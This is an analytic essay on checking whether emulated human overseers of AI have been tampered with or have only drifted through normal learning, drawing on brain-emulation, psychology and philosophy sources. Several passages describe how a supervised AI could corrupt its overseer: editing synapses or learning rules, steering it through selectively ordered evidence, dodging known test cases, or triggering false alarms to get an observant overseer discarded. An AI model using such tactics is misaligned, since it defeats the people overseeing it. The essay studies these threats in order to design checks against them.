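# Telling legitimate mental drift from tampering in long-running emulated overseers

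## Emulated overseers and why a fixed check fails

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think, remember and learn as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but some writers on AI safety have proposed emulated people as a workforce for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would improve AI systems faster than ordinary humans could follow. An overseer is an emulation whose job is to judge or approve what AI systems do.

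An overseer might serve for years of subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, which can run faster or slower than the clock outside. Over those years it would learn the work, tire of parts of it and change its mind about some things. Any such change in its abilities, judgments or values is drift, whatever the cause. Much of it is welcome, because a supervisor should learn from the cases it handles. But somebody may also have changed the overseer on purpose, so a checker must work out whether experience or an adversary made the difference. Checking that the overseer has stayed the same doesn't help, because experience alone would have changed it too.

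Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. People want a trusted person's judgment for cases nobody foresaw, which are the cases where a simulation is least reliable.

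### Where emulation stands in 2026

Work on human brains has barely begun. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of the same report, puts the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse (the contact between two neurons) at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Complete wiring maps, called connectomes, exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

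A map of a brain's wiring is not enough to run an emulation. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced a fruit fly brain connected to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* traces the brain model to a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues and adds that Eon had not released the new link to the body. (Shiu is also a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation report, which discloses that he holds equity in Eon.) *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, distinguishes the 2024 model's measurements from its assumptions. The model's builders took from the map which neurons touch and how many times, but they gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Such a map also doesn't show how a contact changes when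 the animal learns.

Models with as many neurons as a human brain also exist, but they don't copy a brain's individual connections. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 run at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of real speed for about five minutes of biological time. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reached 100 trillion synapses, also with a model derived from brain imaging. To save memory, the program regenerated synapses from a rule on demand instead of storing them, so they carry no trace of anybody's experience. These runs test supercomputers but do not bring the emulation of a person any closer.

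According to Schons, a viable emulation would need the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and changes in the wiring that follow from activity. No existing model has all of these. He still expects a human brain on a computer within the next few decades, while *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a model built on a primate connectome ten years away. Most current models leave out learning, and learning will make an overseer hard to check.

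### The case for emulated overseers, and the price

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity compared with AI systems. They copy specific people and so start out with human values. Once one exists, its owners can copy it as easily as any software and run it faster as hardware improves. A project four years ahead of its rivals, with emulations running at a thousand times human speed, would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. Salamon also imagines repeatedly testing an emulation from the same starting point and giving it a carefully limited role. The dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan for human emulations before 2040. Its organiser finds the plan attractive because it would run alignment researchers (people who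 try to make AI systems do what humans intend) faster instead of making them more productive, and because an emulated human might come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model.

More detailed estimates do not support that speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, puts the limit at about five times real time. The simulator has to advance every neuron in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must synchronise before the next step. At five times real time, each step can last 20 microseconds, and the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes about 11. At ten times real time, each step could last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic. One emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip), mainly because the chips have to hold all the synapses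 in memory. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour.

These numbers are adequate as orders of magnitude but deserve some caution. According to the memo's author, the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the working. The memo also puts the synapse data at 3 to 5 petabytes and a chip's memory at 80 gigabytes, which implies 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so the published range seems to depend on further compression. On these numbers, Salamon's four-year lead allows twenty years of work, not four thousand. A subjective year of uninterrupted running takes 73 days and costs about $70 million, and any check that runs a second copy over the same period for comparison costs the same again. By the memo's estimate of the world's stock of AI chips, 1% of that stock could run about twenty emulations in 2026.

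Besides objecting to the cost, the memo questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Researchers can inspect the internal states of language models much more closely than those of a brain, and they will have put far more effort into designing and testing the models. Humans are not obviously trustworthy, and even a perfect emulation would face circumstances no human has. If the builders got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Schons came to the subject hoping that emulation would help to align AI, but is now less sure that it would, given how fast AI is moving. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished human emulation would help humanity greatly, but argues that a research programme is much more likely to stop partway, having mostly sped up AI.

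The case for emulations is that each begins as a specific person, with a history others can investigate and familiar kinds of motives. Nobody can yet offer that for an AI system, however many tests it has passed. An emulation also doesn't come from the training that produced the supervised AI, so it is less likely to share that AI's faults. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are considering the overseer at different times. That case is strongest on the overseer's first day, while the memo's doubts about learning rules and strange circumstances grow with every subjective month. An overseer could start out more trustworthy than any AI but not stay that way, so the people relying on it would need a way to find out.

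### The adversary and the two forms of tampering

Faulty learning rules and odd working conditions change an overseer unintentionally, but an adversary could also do so on purpose. The most worrying potential adversary is the AI system under supervision, because its plans go ahead only if the overseer approves them. An operator, a rival company, or a government could also tamper with the overseer. Salamon remarks that "Big Brother" could restart people from saved copies to keep their goals in a chosen arrangement.

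One form of tampering is a state edit, an unauthorised change written directly into the emulation's stored values or into the program that runs it. An AI with access to the data centre might weaken the synapses that make the overseer uneasy about a certain kind of request, if it could find them. It might instead alter the learning rule. The memo collects biological evidence that small changes to this machinery can have large effects: SSRI antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and swapping a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. The memo presents these as warnings about how an honest builder could get an emulation slightly wrong. Applying them to software relies on an analogy with living brains, but if the analogy holds, an adversary could introduce the same errors deliberately.

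The other form of tampering is input manipulation, which means changing the overseer's mind, without a break-in, by controlling what it sees, hears or reads. A supervised AI writes much of what its overseer reads. Over thousands of cases, it can choose which evidence comes first, or arrange for each suspicion to waste a day of the overseer's time, until the overseer has fewer suspicions. Every synapse then changes by the ordinary rules of learning, so a check that would catch a state edit may miss input manipulation entirely.

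### Why a hash cannot certify a running mind

A standard way to check whether a file has been altered is to use a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same data always gives the same digest, but changing a single bit of the data unpredictably flips about half the digest's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same digest. A checker can therefore compute the digest H(S₀) of a saved state S₀, store it securely, and compute the digest again a year later. If the two match, the petabytes of saved data are intact.

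A fixed check works for a snapshot, which is a saved state that the checker keeps unchanged as a reference. It also works for the simulator's program and for an overseer at rest. If the checker hashes the state when the emulation stops for the night and again before it restarts, any edit made in between will show. The same check suits a language model whose developers have finished training it, because the stored weights then stay the same, whereas a brain keeps learning while it is in use.

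According to the memo, a human brain has 170 trillion synapses. If just one in a million changes strength over a subjective day, 170 million stored values change, and so does the digest. A single changed value would also change the digest, so comparing the two digests can't show whether one value changed or 170 million did. An emulation's state consists of all its stored values at one moment, including its neurons' voltages, which the simulator updates 10,000 times per simulated second. The test H(Sₜ) = H(S₀) therefore fails after one step, whether the overseer is honest or corrupted.

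The checker could hash only the part that should not change. This works for the program, but for the mind it would require a block of synapses that holds the overseer's values and nothing it learns from its cases, and nobody has found one. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", programming so tangled that no piece can be cleanly separated. Chaining the digests of successive saved states can protect the record of what happened, but it can't show whether a change was legitimate. One could also keep the synapses from changing, as in most present-day models, and the hash would then work on them. But according to the memo, a frozen emulation would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, because it could not form a memory of the case in front of it.

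### Why a fixed list of answers fails too

The overseer's judgments may stay stable even though its stored values change. A checker could therefore give it a thousand sample cases on its first day, record its verdicts, and repeat the same cases after a year.

Suppose that in its fourth month the overseer catches an AI system using a routine request for extra computing time as cover for copying itself elsewhere. From then on it refuses requests of that sort, including eleven on the test's list that it approved on day one. The test counts these refusals as eleven wrong answers, even though the overseer has become better at its job. Even without such an incident, if a year's experience gives each of the thousand verdicts an independent 1% chance of changing for good reasons, the probability that at least one changes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

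Suppose an adversary alters an overseer on one narrow matter, affecting a fraction p of all the cases it might meet. A list of n cases drawn at random misses the alteration with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the alteration affects one case in ten thousand, a list of a thousand misses it about 90% of the time, and the checker would need some 30,000 cases to reduce that to 5%. These figures are optimistic because they assume the alteration is unrelated to the choice of cases on the list. An adversary who knows the list will leave those answers unchanged, and the overseer will pass every time, however long the list is. Keeping the list secret offers limited protection, because each check leaves a memory of the questions in the overseer's state, where anyone able to edit that state could presumably look for them.

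Updating the list doesn't solve the problem. If the overseer's latest verdicts become the new standard, any earlier corruption becomes part of that standard. If outsiders write the new answers, they have to know better than the overseer what its experience should have taught it, in which case they may not need an overseer.

### False alarms and missed tampering

A check can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a result that flags an untampered overseer. Missed tampering is a result that passes a tampered one. Their rates are separate quantities:

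- α, the false-alarm rate, is the probability of a flag given that nobody has tampered.
- β, the miss rate, is the probability of a pass given that somebody has.

The false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β mean little unless they are reported together. Hashing a running overseer gives a β of 0, but the check is worthless because its α is 1, so a flag carries no information. After a year of service, a check that compares the overseer's verdicts with a fixed list of answers and tolerates no mismatch is nearly as uninformative, and a careful adversary can still get past it. Accepting up to, say, twenty changed verdicts lowers α but also lets an adversary change up to twenty verdicts without being flagged.

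The two errors also have different consequences. After a false alarm, the overseer's employers may discard a sound overseer and everything it has learned, losing experience that cost tens of millions of dollars per subjective year. An AI system that discovered what triggers the alarm could set it off deliberately to remove an overseer that had become too observant. If the check misses tampering, an overseer chosen by the adversary stays in its post and is considered sound. The number of changed verdicts a checker should accept depends on the relative weight of these errors and on the overseer's expected drift, which is the range of change that untampered copies would show over the same period and work. A digest or a list of first-day answers doesn't provide that range.

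## How much an untampered mind changes

Nobody can measure an overseer's expected drift yet, because no human emulation exists. The available figures come from living people and animals, and we can apply them to an emulation only by analogy.

The figures also depend heavily on the timescale. People choose differently after a day of hard mental work, reverse some of their moral judgments within a week, and reorder their values over decades. Sleep undoes some of these changes while others accumulate, so a single yearly rate of drift would mislead a checker.

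### A day of hard work

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, kept 40 people at computer tasks for six and a quarter hours. In one task, a letter appeared every 1.6 seconds and participants judged whether it matched an earlier one. A group of 24 compared it with the letter three places back, which is hard, while the other 16 compared it with the letter just before. After every 24 letters, each person made four choices between a small reward and €50 that came with a longer wait, a harder mental task, a tougher cycling session or worse odds in a lottery. The researchers had set the small rewards so that everyone started the day choosing them about half the time.

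By the end of the day, the people with the hard tasks were more often choosing options that spared them waiting or effort, though they were no more averse to a gamble. The other group's choices did not shift this way. The usual signs of tiredness did not reveal the difference. Both groups stayed above 80% accuracy on the letter tasks, and accuracy fell no faster in the group with the hard ones. Both groups also reported similar increases in fatigue. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that people kept up their effort on the letter tasks because correct answers earned money, whereas they couldn't easily tell what a careful choice was worth.

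An overseer might likewise still do well on test questions in the evening, even though it has begun to approve borderline requests to avoid the effort of investigating them. This extrapolates a long way from a study of 40 people and small sums of money, and researchers disagree about how fatigue affects choices. Wiehler and colleagues saw a shift toward options that took little effort or waiting, but no significant change in how consistently people chose. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) compared 60 to 90 minutes of taxing work with relaxing videos and concluded that fatigue makes choices less stable. A shift would move the centre of an overseer's expected range, whereas instability would widen it. Whether fatigue carries over from one task to the next at all has also been controversial,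 according to an earlier day-long study, *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*.

Whether an emulation would tire in this way depends on what its builders simulate. Wiehler and colleagues also measured glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signalling chemical, in a region that people use for mental control. After the day's work, the level was higher in the hard-task group, and the researchers propose that the brain limits its use of control to prevent a harmful build-up. Their evidence is correlational, and the gap arose mainly because the level unexpectedly fell in the easy-task group. If they are right, an emulation would tire as a person does only if it simulated the relevant chemistry. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, list cell metabolism among the processes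 whose effects on behaviour may be very hard to detect without specific tests, so builders might leave it out. An emulation that had the build-up but not the clearance that seems to happen during sleep could start each day more tired than the last.

### A week between two verdicts

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by doing something that would kill one. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the person definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

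About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, so a participant who had endorsed the act now rejected it, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, and their rate ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. More than half the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts. At a 14% reversal rate, an untampered person judging a thousand equally hard cases would reverse about 140 verdicts within a week, and a checker who tolerated only twenty would flag practically everyone.

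Most of the changes in verdict look like wavering over close calls. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people had instead thought about the dilemmas and changed their minds for good reasons, by bringing 241 of the participants back for a third session after another week. A considered change should last, but people who had reversed a verdict had almost five times the odds of reversing again. Questionnaires on open-mindedness and reflective thinking did not predict who would change in the way this explanation required. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about a dilemma, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

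Some of it may also be measurement error. People answering an online survey for a dollar have little reason to reflect, and an overseer whose verdicts have consequences would probably take more care. Its routine cases would presumably be more clear-cut than a choice between one death and five. Still, answers to the dilemmas were about as stable as is usual in moral psychology. The correlation between the first two sessions was .66, compared with correlations between .44 and .82 in other tests of moral judgment and moral attitudes.

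A single reversed verdict is weak evidence of anything. If the overseer goes back and forth on the same case, the case is probably close. A reversal that persists needs an explanation, but learning could explain it as easily as tampering.

### Years of personality and values

Psychologists usually express long-term stability as the correlation r between people's scores at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to the others and about 0 if early scores no longer predict later ones. If the standard deviation of scores, σ, is the same at both times, the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)), not counting any shift common to everyone.

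For personality traits, Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) re-estimated the results of old, small studies and arrived at a one-year r of .96. If people keep changing at a constant rate, which the blog's author cautions may be false, that implies about .65 after ten years. By the formula, a typical change is then 0.28σ after one year and 0.84σ after ten. Someone who starts at the median for caution and becomes more cautious by those amounts would be more cautious than about 61% of people after a year and 80% after ten. An overseer's personality could plausibly change noticeably within a decade without any tampering.

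*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a more recent synthesis of longitudinal studies, reports that measures of narrow facets and maladaptive traits are less stable than measures of broad traits. This is a problem for anyone checking for tampering, because an overseer's wariness of one kind of request is a very narrow facet, and a checker could learn little about it from a stable conscientiousness score.

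Values, the general principles people use to set priorities, matter more to an overseer's job than most personality traits. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys from 2008 to 2020. Participants rated the importance of values such as security, achievement and benevolence. The average correlation between ratings was .53 for neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, and .44 over the full twelve years.

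Those numbers make values look far less stable than personality, but much of the instability is probably noise in the answers. Suppose the correlation between answers given t years apart is r(t) = c·aᵗ, where c reflects noise that is the same at any interval and a is the true stability per year. Neighbouring surveys were two years apart on average, so c·a² ≈ .533, and the twelve-year correlation gives c·a¹² ≈ .441. Dividing the second by the first gives a¹⁰ ≈ .83, so a ≈ .98 and c ≈ .55. The values themselves would then have a stability of about .80 over twelve years. Leijen and colleagues did not make this rough calculation, but their data fit it reasonably well, since the correlations after three years (.525) were barely lower than those after one (.532 and .549). A checker who mistook this noise for steadily accumulating drift would expect far too much change after ten years, while one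 who ignored it would get false alarms from the first month. Psychologists use a statistic called the reliable change index to separate noise from real change.

A lone overseer has no peers to be ranked against, so another of the study's measures fits it better. Leijen and colleagues ranked nine values for each person and compared that person's order in 2008 with the order in 2020. The median correlation was .70, but for a quarter of the people it was .47 or less, and a few had almost exactly reversed their order. Those few would all have failed a test that required the median correlation, whether their values had really changed or they had misread the scale. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan* emphasises that people differ in how they change, so averages by age are also of little use for checking one person.

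It might help to scan somebody older. In the Dutch data, the youngest generation changed most, with an average correlation of .48 between the two orders, against .64 for the baby boomers. Using long-running German surveys, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before. The evidence on personality is less clear. Several studies suggest that stability peaks in midlife and declines in old age, but *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) notes that this pattern has not appeared consistently and examines how far it depends on the choice of method.

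According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), humans seem to store their values as a distributed mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, so experience can change the values of even the most settled adult. An overseer that learns a better heuristic for spotting deception may, as a result, come to value candour more and efficiency less without having reconsidered either.

### Long isolated duty

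The people in these surveys had families, holidays and ordinary jobs. Crews who spend the winter in Antarctica or take part in simulated Mars missions live more like an overseer, since they do demanding work for months with the same few companions. They are still a poor match because the crews are small and selected for the task, and they know when they will go home, while an overseer might serve for years with no set end date.

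A thought experiment separates some of the effects of isolation from those of speed. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* borrows the idea of a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon, in which a year passes inside the room for every day outside. Researchers shut in such a room wouldn't hear objections from colleagues outside, so they could easily waste months on a wrong idea, and a group would be prone to groupthink. The essay adds that an emulation would be better off in that it doesn't age and can communicate with the outside world, although at 365 times normal speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take more than six minutes.

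At five times normal speed, the limit estimated in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, the delay is less extreme but still substantial. If a human colleague takes a day to answer a question, the overseer waits five subjective days, and a weekly meeting happens once every five subjective weeks. In subjective time, other people's objections would therefore correct its judgment less often than they correct an ordinary employee's. The overseer would probably drift more as a result, or at least in odder directions, but studies of isolated crews can't be used to estimate how much, because crew members think at the same speed as their companions.

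### Neurons that change while behaviour does not

Brains change even when behaviour does not, so a checker that examined an emulation's stored values instead of its psychology would still have to allow for normal drift. In many brain areas, representational drift gradually changes which neurons respond to a particular sight, smell or place. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, this happens over days to weeks even when experimenters do nothing to cause it, and its size varies with the brain area and the stimulus.

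A toy example shows how behaviour can stay the same despite this drift. Suppose a cell adds up the activity of two neurons and triggers a response when the total reaches 4. If the first neuron's activity falls from 3 to 1 while the second's rises from 1 to 3, the total is still 4 and the response is the same. Real brains have far more neurons, and so far more ways to rearrange activity without changing behaviour. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* describes studies in which individual neurons dropped out of a memory while statistical features of the active group, or simpler patterns in its joint activity, persisted. Researchers still dispute whether drift is a fault the brain must compensate for, a help in learning new things, or a way of marking when a memory formed.

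Researchers also dispute what causes drift, and a checker would need to know the cause to predict the drift's size. If the stored synapse values change at random, their typical distance from the snapshot grows with the square root of time. If experience pushes them steadily in one direction, the distance grows in proportion to time. A checker who measured the drift over one month would predict 3.5 times as much after a year in the first case and 12 times as much in the second. Experiments support neither extreme. *Sensory experience steers representational drift* cites a finding that daily exposure to an odour halves drift in the piriform cortex, an area that processes smells, but also cites studies in which experience made responses in the hippocampus less stable.

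Some of what researchers record as drift may not involve lasting changes in the brain's circuits. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* traces part of it to changes in an animal's state, such as arousal or running, which affect many brain areas at once. For *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of fourteen adults who looked at images in six sessions over two to four weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more differently people looked at the same images. Their brains may have responded differently partly because their eyes supplied different input.

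Brain areas also differ in how much they drift. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses over months in the first brain area to process smells, even though new neurons keep joining it. Responses change much more in the piriform cortex, a later stage of the same pathway, and *Wider Than the Sky* links this to how unpredictable smells are. There is little direct evidence from humans. In *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code*, a program that identified tastes from brain scans did worse when it was trained and tested on scans from different days, but a similar program for odours did not do significantly worse.

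If a faithful emulation drifts in the same way, comparing its current stored values with the snapshot's will show an enormous number of differences, most of which don't affect the overseer's judgment. Their total size may mainly reflect how long the overseer has been running. A change in a normally stable area would be more suspicious than one in an area that drifts, but nobody has a map of normal drift for the human brain. The animal recordings can't supply one, because they mostly show neurons' activity, and a checker would be comparing stored synapses. Drift would also make a tool that reads the overseer's suspicions from particular neurons stop working unless somebody recalibrated it periodically, probably against the overseer's own reports, which are only as trustworthy as the overseer.

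### Errors in the rules for learning

An overseer can also change because its builders made small errors in the rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear. The 2026 memo compares the result to a person who, after long exposure to a drug, is recognisably the same but has altered learning, emotional control and personality. The overseer might even enter states that no biological brain can reach.

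The memo's argument depends on the difference between fast and slow changes in the brain. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds from one millisecond to the next, and this fast activity seems robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. Changes over hours and days depend on much more complicated chemistry and are harder to observe. The methods that show individual synapses in detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can image the same synapse again a week later. A newly started emulation could therefore seem perfectly normal while its learning rules were wrong.

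Suppose the simulator strengthens one kind of connection 0.1% too much every night. Nobody would notice the error the next morning, but if nothing corrects it, the excess after a year is 1.001³⁶⁵ − 1, or about 44%. A living brain presumably has ways of correcting such an excess, but the builders would have to emulate those correctly too.

Linssen and Koene propose functional tests to catch emulation errors. They define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the original person, and they would measure it with both network and behavioural tests. Network tests measure how often neurons fire, the intervals between their signals and how closely they synchronise. These tests can expose faults in the simulation itself. For example, if its time steps are too long, neurons may fire together artificially, an effect that gradually disappears as the steps get shorter. Behavioural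 tests cover memory, planning, attention, language and the recall of personal memories. The aim is to match the original person's results rather than to score highly, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too.

They also suggest running variants of an emulation with different time steps or numerical precision and comparing them. This could help identify drift caused by the simulator. If the more precise variants consistently stay calm over a simulated month of work while the less precise ones become irritable, the simulator is probably causing the irritability. But the comparison would not reveal a wrong learning rule that all the variants share.

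Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. They expect that becoming an emulation will itself change someone's personality, desires and goals, so they recommend testing directly after the upload, before such reactions complicate the comparison. That timing is sensible for judging the quality of the copy, but it gives faulty learning the least time to show. They also warn that running for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage an emulation. The original person can't serve as a standard a year later, even if they survived the scan, because they will have had different experiences since then.

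If a simulator has a faulty rule, every untampered copy running on it would be subject to that rule, so the rule's effects count as expected drift. A check for tampering could correctly find none in an overseer that is no longer fit for its job. If an adversary had altered the rule, the symptoms might be identical, but a hash of the simulator's program would reveal the edit.

### Where the human data run out

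The best long-term studies of values cover only part of what a checker would want to know. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only a handful of studies that followed adults over time. Most of the evidence spans three months to three years and comes from people who were easy to recruit. The two longest studies followed Germans for 18 and 26 years, and one of those samples consisted of peace activists.

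More data of this kind would not settle the matter, because an overseer would lack many of the causes of change in human lives. Leijen and colleagues mention physical decline, parenthood, retirement, wars and economic crises as possible reasons adults' values change. An overseer doesn't age or retire, and it need not become a parent, so in these respects it might change less than a person does. But nobody has lived at five times normal speed, known that identical copies of themselves exist, or spent years without a biological body, and any of these might change someone a great deal. Human figures therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit for an overseer, and an adversary could exploit whatever margin the checker allows for this uncertainty.

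The human studies also measure how much different people vary in the way they change, whereas expected drift concerns copies of a single person. Those copies might end up very similar, or small accidents early on might make them very different. Studies of different people can't show which, because each participant lived through those years only once, but running several control copies could.

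## What makes a change of mind legitimate

Even a checker who knew an overseer's expected range of drift exactly would need a standard for which changes to accept. An honest overseer could fall outside that range after discovering something its other copies never came across.

A change of mind might be acceptable because it is small or leaves the overseer's core commitments alone, because the overseer approves of it, or because it came about in the right way. Philosophers have tested versions of these criteria on imaginary people, mostly to decide when a promise still binds someone or when someone is responsible for an action. Their conclusions apply here only by analogy, because a checker is deciding whether to keep relying on an overseer's verdicts.

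### Small changes and core commitments

The size of the change is the easiest criterion to apply, because a checker can count changed verdicts without deciding which are right. But the count depends on which earlier state the checker compares against. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, distinguishes psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience, acting on an earlier intention or still having an old character trait, and it comes in degrees. Continuity needs only an unbroken chain of such links. Someone may have forgotten a day twenty years ago, but the chain is intact if on every day since then they remembered the day before.

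Comparing an overseer with its state a month ago tests only the last month of change. If the monthly check accepts two changed verdicts in a thousand, an adversary can change two more every month and reach 120 after five years without failing a check. Comparing the overseer with its original snapshot would reveal all 120, but it would also count the changes that came from legitimate learning.

The checker could instead ignore the total and protect a few core commitments. In *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (2013), Mele calls a value "unsheddable" over a stretch of time if, roughly, the person can neither get rid of it nor greatly weaken it during that time. If an overseer had a value that was unsheddable from January to December but lacks it in December, it can't have reasoned its way out, so something else must have removed it. This would be an excellent test, but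 nobody knows which of a person's values are unsheddable. The Dutch surveys give little reason to think we could identify them, since a few participants almost reversed the order of their values within twelve years.

An adversary may also not need to change an overseer's core commitments. An overseer could remain committed to human control of AI while its estimate of how often a request for extra computing time hides another purpose drops from one in fifty to one in five thousand. That small change to a factual belief may be all the adversary wants. But a large change can be entirely legitimate, as when an overseer discovers that an AI system has been deceiving it for months.

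### The earlier self's approval

Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a later self and not as him. In middle age he does ask. According to Parfit, his wife might reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that the young man no longer exists.

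Normally, whoever receives a promise can waive it. Parfit makes an exception for clouded judgment, as when a smoker begs for cigarettes from a friend who has promised to withhold them. He says extreme stress and pain are similar cases. But the middle-aged Russian may be clear-headed. If his wife is still bound by her promise, it is because losing his ideals has made him, in the relevant sense, a different person.

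In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses Parfit's own principles to argue against this conclusion. If one self can't bind another by a promise, the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. The wife's links to the woman who made the promise have also weakened over the intervening years, which Beck puts at twenty. The husband has kept many of his memories and traits, which should give him at least some right to release her. Beck even argues that if the change of ideals counts as a death, it makes her a widow, and the document gives a say only to a wife.

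Employers who held an overseer to the opinions of its first-day snapshot would be in the wife's position. Beck's point about her applies less strongly to them, because a fast-running overseer lives through more years than they do, but his point about binding a later self applies in full. An overseer can't learn from its work if it is never allowed to disagree with its first-day self.

The story also leaves out why the ideals faded. In the 1984 version, which Beck quotes, the young man calls his possible successor a "corrupted later self", but he makes that judgment in advance. His precautions look wise if comfort wore his ideals down. But he could instead have spent those years among the peasants and found that they would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. Knowing that might have changed the young man's mind too. An earlier self's disapproval means little if that self doesn't know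 what the later self learned. But the more of the later self's experience it acquires, the more it becomes the later self, and the less independent its opinion is.

### The present self's approval

Asking the overseer whether it approves of how it has changed seems almost pointless, because it will judge its new values by those same values. Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will sets a more demanding standard for present approval. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) explains that Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires about which first-order desires should lead to action. Someone who wants both to exercise and to relax may also want to act on the desire to exercise. For Frankfurt, people act freely when they can choose which of their desires they act on.

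Frankfurt's theory of responsibility works in a similar way. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) describes Frankfurt's example of a willing drug addict, who is glad to have his craving but would take the drug even if he weren't. By endorsing the craving he makes it his own, so he may be to blame for acting on it, whereas an addict who hates the craving may not be. An overseer that approves doubtful requests late in the evening and wishes it didn't would be at odds with itself, like the unwilling addict, but one that considers its leniency good sense would not be.

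Alfred Mele devised the case of Ann and Beth to show that such approval isn't enough. Cyr quotes Matt King's version in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, and she does only as much teaching, research and committee work as she must. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so psychologists identify the hierarchy of values that drives Ann, and neuroscientists implant it in Beth and erase whatever competes with it. Afterwards, both women fully support the way they live when they reflect on it critically.

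Beth satisfies Frankfurt's conditions as well as Ann does, because the two now have the same relevant psychological features. Yet many people feel that Beth isn't responsible for acting on her new values. If they are right, the difference must lie in the women's histories. Cyr's *Carving a Life from Legacy* retells a more violent version in which a kind woman wakes up with a killer's values. The manipulators have left her memory intact, so her wish to kill a neighbour surprises her, but she thinks it over and endorses it. An overseer might report a similar surprise after a crude edit, but a careful adversary would presumably alter its memory as well, or make the change slowly.

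### The history of the change

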